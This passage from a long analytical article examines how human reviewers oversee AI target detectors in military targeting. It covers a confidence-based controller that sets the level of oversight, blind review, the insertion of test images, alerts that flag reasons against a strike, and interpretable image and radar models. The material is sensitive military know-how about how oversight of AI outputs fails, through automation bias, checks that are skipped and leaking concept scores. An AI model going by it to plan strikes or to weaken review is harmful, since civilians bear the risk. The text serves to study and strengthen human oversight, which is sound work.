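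The standard method is awkward to use in the military because staff rotate often. An analyst's accuracy also changes during a shift and with the length of the queue, and it may be lower when the analyst can see the machine's answer. A system that learned from rested analysts working without the machine's answer would send too many images to tired ones.

### A controller that sets the level of oversight

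In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the US Army War College, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff apply abstention to the whole targeting process. They expect a large war to produce thousands of targets a day and worry that a queue for human inspection would give the enemy time to move or attack. They propose a controller that decides which stages a person must verify for each candidate target.

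The controller takes two inputs from 0 to 100, the model's confidence and the risk tolerance that the commander sets with a dial. It sorts each input into low, moderate or high, and a rule for each of the nine combinations sets the level of human involvement. Involvement is greatest when confidence and risk tolerance are both low, and least when both are high.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories, so that a small change near a boundary doesn't switch the result. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 is half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 is half moderate and half high. Four rules apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The controller assigns 0 to minimum involvement, 0.5 to moderate and 1 to maximum, then takes the weighted average of the rules' results. If two of the four rules give moderate involvement,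 one gives minimum and one gives maximum, the average is 0.5. The result is minimum involvement if the average is below 0.25, maximum if it is above 0.75, and moderate if it is in between.

| Oversight | What people do |
|---|---|
| Maximum | Verify the AI's output at every stage before the candidate moves on |
| Moderate | Inspect the output if the model's confidence or the estimated risk to civilians and friendly forces misses a strict threshold, then make the final decision |
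| Minimum | Make the final decision only |

At every level, an officer must validate the target and authorise the strike, so the proposal keeps a human in the loop. Unlike a fixed approval gate, it also lets people give ambiguous candidates more attention. Lowrance and colleagues left testing it for future work.

The controller's main weakness is that it treats the softmax score as the probability that the target is there. The paper warns that a classifier trained on exposed targets in summer is likely to make mistakes with partly concealed ones in winter, but neither of the controller's inputs measures how unfamiliar an image is. If the model mislabels a concealed vehicle with high confidence and the commander's risk tolerance is high, the image skips every check except the last.

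Suppose 80 candidates score above 90 percent and get minimum oversight. If the scores are well calibrated, at most about eight should be false. The unit then moves to an area where a common farm machine resembles a rocket launcher, and another 100 false candidates score just as high. The final officer now receives 180 candidates that no analyst has looked at, and up to about 108 of them are false.

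An officer who checks every candidate properly but wrongly accepts 10 percent of the false ones lets through about 11 false candidates. If an equally good analyst had checked them first and the two made unrelated mistakes, only about one would get through. An officer who approves half of the candidates without judging them lets through 59 false ones, or six if the analyst had checked first. A person always makes the final decision, but that may be the only human check.

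At the minimum level, the final officer would also be the only person who could reject a candidate that is correctly labelled but not a lawful target, such as the armoured vehicle near the school or the former barracks.

Lowrance and colleagues argue that checking every image can be too slow when friendly troops are about to be overrun, and that commanders should be able to accept more risk then. This is reasonable in open country, with vehicles and conditions that the army has tested. But a commander under attack is likely to accept more risk just when smoke, damage and concealment make the images less like those used in testing. Civilians also bear part of this risk.

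The controller can take more inputs, so engineers could add a measure of unfamiliarity or the difference in radar angle. A separate rule should send any candidate flagged by this measure to an analyst, whatever its score, because high confidence could outweigh the warning if it were only averaged in with the other rules. Lowrance and colleagues already want analysts to spot-check raw imagery for objects the AI has missed. Analysts would also need to check a random sample of the high-confidence candidates, or the unit would have little idea how often those labels were wrong.

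## Procedures that make the reviewer look independently

Sending an image to a person helps only if that person examines it instead of repeating the machine's answer. Armies could encourage this with several procedures, most of which other professions already use. The best evidence comes from breast screening and airport baggage checks, so it applies to target review only by analogy. Radiologists and baggage screeners look for something rare and dangerous, and their false alarms usually lead to another examination. A target reviewer mostly sees objects that a detector has already marked, and a false alarm may lead to a strike.

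### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

In judge-first review, the software shows the image without the detector's label or score, and the reviewer records an answer such as "military", "civilian" or "can't tell". The software then shows the label. The reviewer has to look at the image to answer, and investigators can later see whether the reviewer and the detector agreed independently.

This is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement to make people think more carefully. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews this research and reports that withholding the AI's answer, or making people commit to their own answer first, has reduced automation bias more reliably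 than explanations have. But three forcing methods failed when 373 people used AI recommendations to judge whether psychiatric patients might become violent. They failed especially with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

People can still abandon an answer after committing to it. Participants in the simulated drone strikes usually did so when the robot contradicted them. Judge-first review therefore needs a rule for disagreements, because much of its benefit may disappear if reviewers can change their answer after seeing the label. When the two conflict, the software could treat the reviewer's original answer as a refusal that only another person can overturn, and only with new evidence.

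Even with the label hidden, the reviewer knows that the detector must have flagged the image. A unit can prevent this by mixing in images that the detector did not flag. Adding one for each of the 585 candidates in the earlier worked example would double the review time from 49 hours to 98, but reviewers may also find some of the objects that the detector missed.

A Swedish breast-screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, used a similar arrangement with real patients. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each X-ray without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Adding the AI to the usual two radiologists worked better than the two alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist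 plus the AI found about 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, though the result established only that the pair was no worse. The study had no group of radiologists who saw the AI's result first, so it can't show how much the blinding helped.

### Delays and written reasons

The simplest way to slow a reviewer down is to lock the "approve" button for a minute. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reviews experiments on this kind of delay. The delay removed mistakes in easy searches, where people had become so used to finding nothing that they pressed the button too soon. In difficult searches, making people look longer did not reduce the number of targets they missed.

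A lock might therefore stop a reviewer from clicking "accept" by reflex, but it probably won't help them interpret a blurred picture. It would also add almost ten hours of waiting across 585 candidates.

Delay is more useful when people use it to get new information. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a report for the American research organisation CNA, describes an attack helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and thought they might be laying a bomb. The crew did not have to attack at once, so they moved to another angle and saw that the two were children.

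Requiring written reasons makes a reviewer do something with the review time. The most useful question is probably why the machine might be wrong, since a reviewer can answer "why is this a target?" by copying the machine's label. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes research in which people who had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong relied on it significantly less than people who only saw explanations. However, people often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome, and reviewers under pressure might paste the same sentence into every file.

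The requirement should apply to approvals as well as refusals. In the worked example, a careful reviewer approves 135 candidates. Spending two minutes writing about each would add only 4.5 hours to a 49-hour review.

### A second reader who doesn't know the first answer

Many breast-screening programmes have two people read each set of X-rays. In Germany, two radiologists do this independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may settle the result, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A second reader can catch the first one's mistakes, but people sometimes make less effort when they share a task, an effect psychologists call social loafing.

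In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) measured how thoroughly people inspected imitation breast X-rays. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. They could sharpen only a small area at a time with the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of each image they examined. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second reader in a pair.

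In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second readers could not see their partners' marks, and they worked as hard as people on their own. A person alone found 40 percent of the targets, and a pair found 71 percent between them. Pairs also raised almost twice as many false alarms, because a mark from either reader counted.

In the second experiment, with 57 new participants, the second readers saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek had scripted these marks to be correct, then left them out of the last 80 images, as if the partner had become tired.

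| Reader | Average time per image | False alarms in 320 images | Targets found in the last 80 images (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.6 seconds | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| First reader | 8.9 seconds | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Second reader, who saw marks | 7.0 seconds | 0.4 | 3.1 |

The second readers spent less time than the first readers but found about as many of the unmarked targets as people working alone. Seeing a colleague's answer harmed their performance less than Cymek had expected. The harm was greater in an earlier experiment, in which participants had two other tasks to do at the same time and second readers checked much less. A targeting officer with a radio, several screens and a queue probably works in conditions closer to those of the earlier experiment.

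The scripted partner never made a false mark, so the experiment doesn't show whether second readers in either group would remove one. Removing a colleague's mistakes is the main job of a second reviewer in targeting.

In the worked example, if two equally good reviewers make unrelated mistakes and both must approve, about 81 real candidates and five false ones pass. The share of approved candidates that are real rises from 63 to 94 percent. But if 40 of the false candidates come from an old record that both reviewers trust, the share rises only from 50 to 65 percent.

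The second reviewer needs to examine only the 135 candidates that the first one approved, which takes about 11 hours. But a reviewer who receives only those candidates knows that the first reviewer approved them all. Mixing in an equal number of rejected candidates would hide the first reviewer's decisions but double the time. In medicine, European guidelines recommend double reading, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries struggle to keep it up because they have too few experienced breast radiologists.

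In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI chose which X-rays needed two readers, to save radiologists' time. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this system or to ordinary double reading. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in January, reports the final results. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same. Cancers found between screenings, many of which screening may have missed, affected 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that the AI system was not substantially worse. Radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do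 with AI.

MASAI is good evidence that people and AI can work well together on images, and that not every image needs two readers. But it did not test independent review, because the radiologists saw the AI's marks. They were also specialists whose patients came back for further tests, so they could learn from their mistakes, something targeting staff can seldom do.

A larger trial, EDITH, has begun in England but has no results yet. It is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to the broadcaster Channel NewsAsia's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

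### Known test images in live work

Airports regularly test their baggage screeners while they work. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. This gives screeners practice with objects they would otherwise almost never see. Under EU rules, screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

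In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a European airport where screeners caught 88 percent of the threat items inserted into X-ray images. But professional screeners who rated 600 of these images judged about a third to be unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through a shoe, and others lay where no attacker would hide them. The problem affected 65 percent of images with loose items in a tray but only 8 percent of those with bags. Screeners could learn to spot bad editing instead of weapons, which would inflate their scores.

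In target review, the equivalent of a hidden gun is a false candidate that the reviewer should refuse. A unit could use unedited false alarms from its archive, such as a farm machine that the detector once labelled as a rocket launcher. The reviewer would see the usual box and label, and the software would reveal the test after the decision. These tests would measure how often reviewers approve false candidates when they are tired, busy and unaware of being tested.

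Inserting test cases might also make reviewers more willing to refuse. In an experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people searched 1,000 luggage images, only 2 percent of which contained a target. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback on those blocks. Participants then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they raised more false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of seven remedies in that research that worked. The others included slower answers and two people searching together.

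Later studies of baggage screening and cervical cancer screening found that staff improved at telling targets from harmless objects. Chen and Howe's own experiments are less encouraging. They compared two readers per image with a single reader who also saw enough test images to make the workload equal. In the more realistic experiment, the readers with test images found more targets and raised more false alarms, but were no better at telling the two apart. Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers.

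If targeting staff react the same way, test images will make them reject more false candidates but also more real ones. That may be a good trade near a city but not for a unit under attack. Feedback can also make people overcorrect. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which readers of breast X-rays were given exaggerated reports of how many cancers they had missed and became too ready to see cancer.

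Test images are most useful at a late approval gate, where most false candidates are already gone and the officer has got used to approving. They carry a risk that airports don't face, because an approved test candidate could reach a crew. The software must make that impossible, and reviewers must never dismiss a real warning because they assume it is a test.

### The age of the data and warnings that block progress

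None of these procedures helps much when everyone relies on the same outdated record. For the former barracks, the reviewer needs to see when somebody last observed soldiers there. The date of the last database edit can mislead, because a clerk may have updated the file yesterday using a photograph from eight years ago. A good display would show the date of the newest observation behind each claim, along with the image.

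Estimates of civilian harm also go out of date. Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that militaries had no standard process or tool for checking whether anything had changed between the estimate and the attack. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, which describes software by Palantir, points out that lists of protected places can be old too. Palantir suggests adding newer sources, such as phone locations, social media posts and reports from aid workers.

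A date in the corner of the screen is easy to overlook, especially if most of the records are old. A stronger design keeps the file from moving forward until the reviewer responds. Palantir's software includes a "collateral concern check", which requires operators to search the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. The search always covers the US no-strike list. Commanders can add other data and repeat the check at several stages.

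However, the users also choose the radius, and halving it reduces the area searched by three quarters. An operator could pass the check without learning about a school just outside the circle.

A warning's effect also depends on the response it requires. An "are you sure?" prompt is likely to change few decisions. In Chen and Howe's experiments, participants had to confirm every answer and could go back to the image, but they changed only 2.8 percent of their answers. A warning about old data would be more effective if the reviewer had to attach a recent image or get a second person's approval to clear it.

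Such rules can delay attacks on real targets. David Deptula, a retired air force general, recalls planners telling him that in 2015, approval for a strike on the Islamic State in Syria could take more than 45 days. He blames limits such as requiring complete certainty, for some strikes, that no civilians would be harmed. A warning about data age need not be so strict. Getting a new drone image of the barracks might take an hour, and the building could still be struck afterward.

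### Limits on cases per hour

A workload limit lets reviewers take their time. If a proper check takes five minutes, the software could send each reviewer no more than 12 candidates an hour. The limit has to count refusals as well as approvals, and it works only if a candidate cannot advance without the reviewer's consent.

Research gives little guidance on how long reviewers can work before their attention declines. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found only four earlier studies of how attention changes during real monitoring work. In one, radar operators became less attentive after 30 minutes when looking for submarines and after 45 minutes when looking for aircraft, but the report gave few details of its methods. Another, of 16 radar operators, found no decline.

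People may speed up without noticing much drop in their effort. In Cymek's first experiment, the average time per image fell from 8.8 to 6.9 seconds over a session of about an hour, although the number of targets found did not clearly fall. A unit could use its own test images to set a limit on how fast candidates reach reviewers, slowing the flow until a slower pace no longer helps them catch more false ones.

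Independent review requires either more staff or fewer targets. Deptula expects a war with China to involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day, and considers tools for checking civilian harm irrelevant to many of them, such as an invasion fleet or a deeply buried command post. That is reasonable for ships at sea, which have few civilians around them, but it is a poor argument for lifting the limit everywhere. A Pentagon official quoted in the same article warned that using speed as an advantage puts civilians at much higher risk.

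### Practice with the system's failures

Officers usually learn about a system's weaknesses from a briefing, but seeing its mistakes firsthand seems to affect people more. Cymek describes an experiment on inspecting metal parts in which some participants were told that their partner was highly experienced. The partner found only 66 percent of the defects. These participants did as well as those who had been told nothing, apparently because both groups could see the partner's mistakes. In another study, people who checked a document after a very reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors. This did not happen when the colleague was less reliable.

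Those partners were human, and people may react differently to software. Still, the results fit the experiments with dots, in which people relied less on a poor computer adviser once they saw the true answers. Reviewers could practise on the detector's real mistakes, mixed with labels it got right, and see the true answer after each one. The examples should include the weather, terrain and vehicles the reviewers are about to face.

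Practising on too many failures could lead reviewers to distrust a detector that is usually right. A unit also needs a record of past mistakes to practise on, and it will have one only if somebody investigates what strikes actually hit.

### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

Targeting software normally searches for evidence that something is a target. Lewis and Ilachinski propose adding software that searches for evidence against an attack. CNA had analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. In Afghanistan, the US military assumed that civilians mostly died because they were near a real target, but in about half of the incidents the people targeted turned out to be civilians themselves, a mistake that more accurate weapons don't prevent.

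The report suggests four kinds of alert as a starting point:

- **New arrivals.** Drone operators often zoom in just before an attack and can miss someone walking into the area. Software would keep watching the wider scene and raise an alert when a person appears.
- **Changes at the site.** Software would compare the images behind the estimate of civilian harm with the latest ones. Extra cars beside a house could mean that a family has moved in.
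- **Swapped vehicles.** A drone may follow the right lorry, lose it behind a building and pick up a different one. Software would check whether it is still the same vehicle.
- **Protected symbols.** A red cross or red crescent can be hard to see through an infrared camera, which doesn't show colours clearly. Software would look for it in the available images. Australia's armed forces have tested this in field experiments.

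Lewis and Ilachinski apply these ideas to the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. The military believed the driver of a car was a suicide bomber, but he worked for an aid organisation. The strike killed ten civilians, including children. An alert about people near the car might have given the commanders a reason to look again, particularly if it had automatically paused the attack.

The driver had also stopped at the aid organisation's office that day. Analysts counted visits to suspicious places as evidence of a threat, but had no similar process for visits that suggested innocence. A map of aid offices, clinics and schools could have been used to alert them to such visits. This account of one strike is plausible, but it was made after the fact, and the report doesn't test whether the alerts would have changed anyone's decision.

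This approach gives reviewers a specific reason to disagree, which most targeting software doesn't do. It also checks for a danger that the target detector may have missed. But the alerts will repeat the detector's mistakes if they come from the same images and a similarly trained model. Radar, a different camera angle or a separate database would make them more independent.

Reviewers may also defer to the alerts, taking the absence of one as proof that no civilians are present, and stop looking. Suppose civilians have entered the target area in 20 of 1,000 planned strikes. A reviewer without the software notices them in ten cases, and the software detects them in 14. Together they catch 17 if the reviewer keeps looking and their mistakes are unrelated, but only 14 if the reviewer leaves the search to the software. In unfamiliar terrain the software might detect only eight, and a reviewer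 who relied on it would then do worse than one without it.

False alerts may also lead reviewers to dismiss every alert. If the software raises an alert in 5 percent of the other 980 strikes, 49 of its 63 alerts will be false.

These are reasons to design the alerts carefully, not to leave them out. An alert should be able to stop an attack, but the absence of one should never count as approval. The screen could display "no search possible under this roof" instead of a green tick. The reviewer could also record the number of people they see before the software shows its own count.

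An army would also have to measure harm to civilians, since sensible precautions can backfire. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots after a few shots hurt people, but CNA found that civilian harm then increased, because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn drivers. CNA also tracked the share of operations that harmed civilians each month. When the share rose in January 2011, CNA alerted the military headquarters, which changed its operations, and the share fell again.

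## Models and explanations that show their reasons

A reviewer who has examined an image independently may still want to know what the detector responded to. If the detector labelled a lorry as a rocket launcher because of tubes on the back, the reviewer can look for the tubes. If it responded mainly to the bare ground around the lorry, the label is much weaker evidence of a launcher. Engineers can provide this information by building an interpretable model or by adding a post-hoc explanation to an opaque one.

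Even in interpretable image models, usually only the last steps are readable. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 colour values. An ordinary opaque network first condenses these into a much shorter list of numbers, and the readable calculation starts from there. If one of those numbers is a score of 0.9 for "gun", a person may be able to follow how the model used that score to reach the label "tank", but not how it calculated the score from the pixels.

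### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of images it saw in training. The first popular one, ProtoPNet, appeared in 2019. It works like this:

1. An opaque network divides the picture into a grid, such as 7 by 7, and turns each square into a list of numbers.
2. The model compares every square with every stored prototype, which is a list of numbers of the same length. The similarity is log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where d is the distance between the two lists and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
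3. For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest similarity found anywhere in the picture.
4. For each possible label, it multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up. The label with the highest total wins.

During training, the software replaces each prototype with the closest matching part of a real training image, so that it can show the user what the prototype looks like.

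Suppose ε is 0.0001 and one prototype for "rocket launcher" shows launch tubes. If the best match in the new picture has a squared distance of 0.1, the similarity is 2.4. A second prototype shows the cab, and its best match has a squared distance of 1 and a similarity of 0.7. With weights of 1, "rocket launcher" scores 3.1. If the two prototypes for "crane lorry" have similarities of 0.7 and 1.8, that label scores 2.5. The analyst can see that the patch matched to the launch tubes decided the result, and can zoom in on it.

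Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, tested how readable such models are in practice. They trained ProtoPNet and two later designs, ProtoPool and PIPNet, on several datasets, including pictures of 200 bird species and 196 car models. ProtoPool lets different labels share prototypes. PIPNet doesn't store prototypes as separate lists, and its parts can count only in favour of a label.

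| Network | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on cars | Prototypes used for birds | Prototypes active in an average bird picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70% | 83% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67% | 83% | 205 | 168 |
| PIPNet | 74% | 86% | 858 | 68 |

A prototype counts as active here if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity in the picture. For any given label, most active prototypes have no weight. In ProtoPNet, each bird species depended on about 14 prototypes on average, few enough for a patient person to read. But a user normally sees only the strongest few, and would have to compare the lists for two species to learn why the model preferred one to the other.

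These accuracy figures are a poor guide to what the designs can achieve. Schlinge and colleagues used similar settings for all three, and most results on birds and cars were 5 to 10 percent below those in the original papers. They also didn't train an opaque model for comparison.

Their findings about the prototypes are more important for targeting. They could often guess what a prototype stood for from a single picture, but the guess often failed when they compared that picture with the matching training image, because the prototype responded to several different things. Many prototypes also covered background. The method proposed with ProtoPNet for deleting those prototypes after training didn't remove them consistently. Accuracy on birds fell from 70.2 to 69.1 percent after the deletion, which Schlinge and colleagues take as a sign that the model had been using the background. That drop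 is no larger than the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence by itself.

The model can also rate two image parts as similar when a person would not. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that deliberate tampering, and even ordinary JPEG compression, could lead ProtoPNet to match parts in ways that made no sense to people. This is a serious problem for a display that presents two image parts side by side as similar. The analyst sees tubes in both and assumes that the model matched the tubes, when it may have matched a dark stripe or the grain of the picture. Showing several training examples for each prototype would make this mistake easier to notice, since the tubes might be missing from some of them.

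### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named features and then calculates the label from those features alone. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, gives a bird's beak shape and wing colour as examples. For a military vehicle, the features might be tracks, a turret and a gun. People choose the features in advance and usually have to mark each one in every training image.

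In this invented example, the model scores each feature from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results to a constant of −3. It then converts the total to a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−total).

| | Score | Weight | Contribution | Contribution after an analyst sets the gun to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Turret | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
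| Gun | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0 |
| Constant | | | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Total | | | 1.11 | −0.69 |
| Probability of "tank" | | | 0.75 | 0.33 |

The analyst looks at the picture, sees that the "gun" is a pipe lying across the vehicle, and sets the "gun" score to 0. The probability falls from 0.75 to 0.33. Unlike a heat map, this design lets a person correct one mistake and see how much it changed the probability.

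The correction leaves the turret score at 0.8, although a vehicle without a gun is less likely to have a turret, because most concept models treat features as independent. Park proposes a model that learns typical combinations of features and updates the rest when a person corrects one. Suppose it gives a 90 percent chance that the vehicle belongs to a tank-like group, in which 98 percent have a gun and 87 percent a turret, and a 10 percent chance that it belongs to a group of carriers, in which 18 percent have a gun and 17 percent a turret. Before the correction, these figures produce the same scores as in the table, 0.9 for the gun and 0.8 for the turret. Once the analyst rules out a gun, the chance of the tank-like group falls to 18 percent and the turret score to about 0.30. The probability of "tank" would then be about 0.22 instead of 0.33.

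This helps if the analyst is right. If the gun is real but hidden under a net, one wrong correction now lowers two scores.

On a standard set of bird pictures, Park's model named the species correctly 72 percent of the time, compared with 67 to 68 percent for the two basic kinds of concept model. It identified 96 percent of the individual features correctly, but a long list is still likely to contain a mistake. With 20 features, each 96 percent reliable and with unrelated errors, the whole list would be correct only 44 percent of the time. An analyst who wanted to rely on the reasons would have to check most of them.

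### Features that carry hidden information

A feature score can contain information beyond whether the feature is present, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model gives tracks a score of 0.93 when the vehicle is in a forest and 0.87 when it is in a town. An analyst reads both as "probably has tracks", but the final calculation can use the difference to factor in the surroundings. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage. A feature score may contain extra information about another feature, or it may reveal more about the label than the true presence or absence of the feature would.

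*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of a model that classifies whether a person is male and improves its results by storing the name of a basketball team in the score for "young". The paper explains that this kind of leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't make the model less accurate, and it may even help on test images that share the same shortcut.

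The same paper describes a test for it. Engineers take the features least related to the label and predict the label from them, once with the true values and once with the model's scores. If the model's scores predict it much better, they must contain information beyond the named features. An army could run this test before buying a model, but it would need test images in which people had marked every feature.

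Leakage undermines both uses of a concept model. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that analysts can no longer read a leaking score as the probability that the feature is present. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds that leakage makes corrections less effective. When an analyst replaces 0.93 with 1, the change also removes the hidden information about the forest, so the label may change for a reason unrelated to tracks.

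Passing on only a yes or no for each feature can reduce leakage, because it leaves less room for extra information. Park uses yes-or-no features and reports that the model doesn't leak, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* finds that weaker leakage can remain in such models. Yes-or-no models also tend to be less accurate, because they can't distinguish a clear detection of a gun from a doubtful one.

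A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four concept models. The standard design scored 0.052 for extra information about the label, and two more complex designs scored about 0.10 and 0.11. The fourth scored only 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its features. Its list of features could be perfectly accurate and still have no effect on the label. Engineers can check for this by changing the feature scores and seeing whether the label changes.

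### Radar models built from scattering points

Radar images are harder for people to read than photographs, so explanations of a model's output would be especially useful for them. Most of the research concerns synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines many echoes collected by a moving aircraft or satellite into one detailed picture. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright spots because flat plates, corners and cylinders reflect the signal differently.

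At high radar frequencies, the total echo is roughly the sum of the echoes from these points, called scattering centres. Software can estimate each point's position, brightness, length and orientation, and how its echo changes with frequency and angle. The length and the change with frequency indicate the shape. For example, an echo that grows in proportion to frequency suggests three plates that meet in a corner if it comes from a single point, or two plates that meet along an edge if it comes from a line.

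*An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses these points to make an opaque network easier to interpret. The method sorts the points into groups, usually six, and trains the network to split its internal numbers into one component for each group. A single final layer multiplies the components by weights and adds them up. Wang and colleagues compare this to recognising an apple by adding 0.35 for red, 0.40 for round and 0.25 for small.

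On the standard radar set of ten military vehicles, Wang's model was right 99.96 percent of the time, the same as the best rival in the comparison. With only ten training images per vehicle, it reached 92 percent and the best rival 88. The readable design did not reduce accuracy on this set, but the set is easy. The training and test images were taken from nearly the same downward angle, 17 and 15 degrees, and Shaya found that a model can identify most of these vehicles from the background alone.

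The model also correctly identified six types of ship in satellite images 85 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the next best model. But it recognised none of the 165 general cargo ships and only 38 of the 121 fishing vessels, while it was almost perfect on bulk carriers and container ships. A readable calculation doesn't prevent such failures, although it might help engineers investigate them.

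Wang and colleagues tested interpretability mainly by measuring how accurately the components reproduced the network's internal numbers. The small errors are useful evidence of faithfulness, but the study didn't test whether an analyst could understand a result such as "component 3, weight 7". Corners and cylinders are also common on civilian lorries. One of the two methods for grouping the points ignores the named shapes, so a component may not match anything an analyst could recognise. Finding the points also takes time, and the paper describes real-time use as a challenge.

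*Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns to divide a target into parts without anyone labelling them. The model then reports how much each part contributed to its classification of the target. The researchers tested it on images of nine types of military vehicle, taken from a different radar angle or in a different month from the training images.

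| Change from training to test images | Accuracy of Zhao's model | Best of ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Radar angle from 26 to 31 degrees | 77.8% | 69.8% |
| Radar angle from 26 to 37 degrees | 80.0% | 72.4% |
| Radar angle from 26 to 45 degrees | 58.8% | 57.9% |
| July to March, at 31 degrees | 70.2% | 69.1% |
| July to March, at 45 degrees | 68.9% | 63.6% |

A different rival came second in each test, so any single rival would have done worse overall than the right-hand column suggests. In the first test, adding the parts to an ordinary radar network raised its accuracy from 59 to 73 percent, which is better evidence that the readable structure helped than a comparison with unrelated models. Still, Zhao's model mislabelled between a fifth and two fifths of the images, far more than a buyer would expect from the near-perfect results on the easier set.

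The learned parts have no names, so the explanation consists of a coloured area and a percentage. In tests on aircraft, the same part contributed most for every type. This result may show how the model recognises an aircraft, but not why it classified the aircraft as one type rather than another.

### Must readable models be less accurate?

The best-known case for interpretable models comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped develop ProtoPNet. In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models...*, Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the model, it would be just as accurate and people could read it, so nobody would need the opaque model. An explanation that matches the model in 90 percent of cases misleads the user in the other 10 percent, and the user can't tell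 which those are. For the 585 candidates in the earlier worked example, about 58 explanations would be misleading.

Rudin also argues that, contrary to common belief, a readable model need not be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of arrests, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Engineers who can read a model can also find and correct mistakes in its data. Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs as well.

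The first argument works best against explanations that approximate the whole model with a simpler one. A heat map supports a narrower claim, such as that the score for "patrol boat" falls when the software hides the bow. That claim can be true even though it leaves out most of the calculation, but the user may mistake it for the complete reason.

The usual reply to the second argument is that images are different. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a model has to construct its own features, and opaque networks are very good at this. Schlinge and colleagues, who favour interpretable models, write that opaque ones still typically classify images better. The radar results show that this isn't always true, but they come from small sets of images in a field where physics already describes what the features should be, and most of the competing models were fairly old designs.

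In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that a well-tested but opaque model can deserve trust, just as doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work because trials have shown that they do. This is a good argument when the conditions of use resemble those of the test. Armies often can't arrange that, since the enemy hides its vehicles and the war may move to terrain that nobody has photographed. Knowing what a model relies on is most useful when its test results may no longer apply.

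Labelling features by hand is also difficult at scale, since marking 20 features in 100,000 training images takes two million judgements. Some methods avoid this by having a language model suggest the features and another model, CLIP, score how well each one matches an image. This moves the opaque part of the system to an earlier stage, and Park points out that the feature labels are then only as reliable as CLIP, which may be wrong about what an individual image contains.

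Rudin's proposal is easiest to apply in the later steps of targeting, where the inputs are facts such as the distance to a school, the age of the last observation or the number of people seen. A short list of rules or a weighted sum can handle these inputs, and a legal adviser can read it. The proposal is much harder to apply to the detector.

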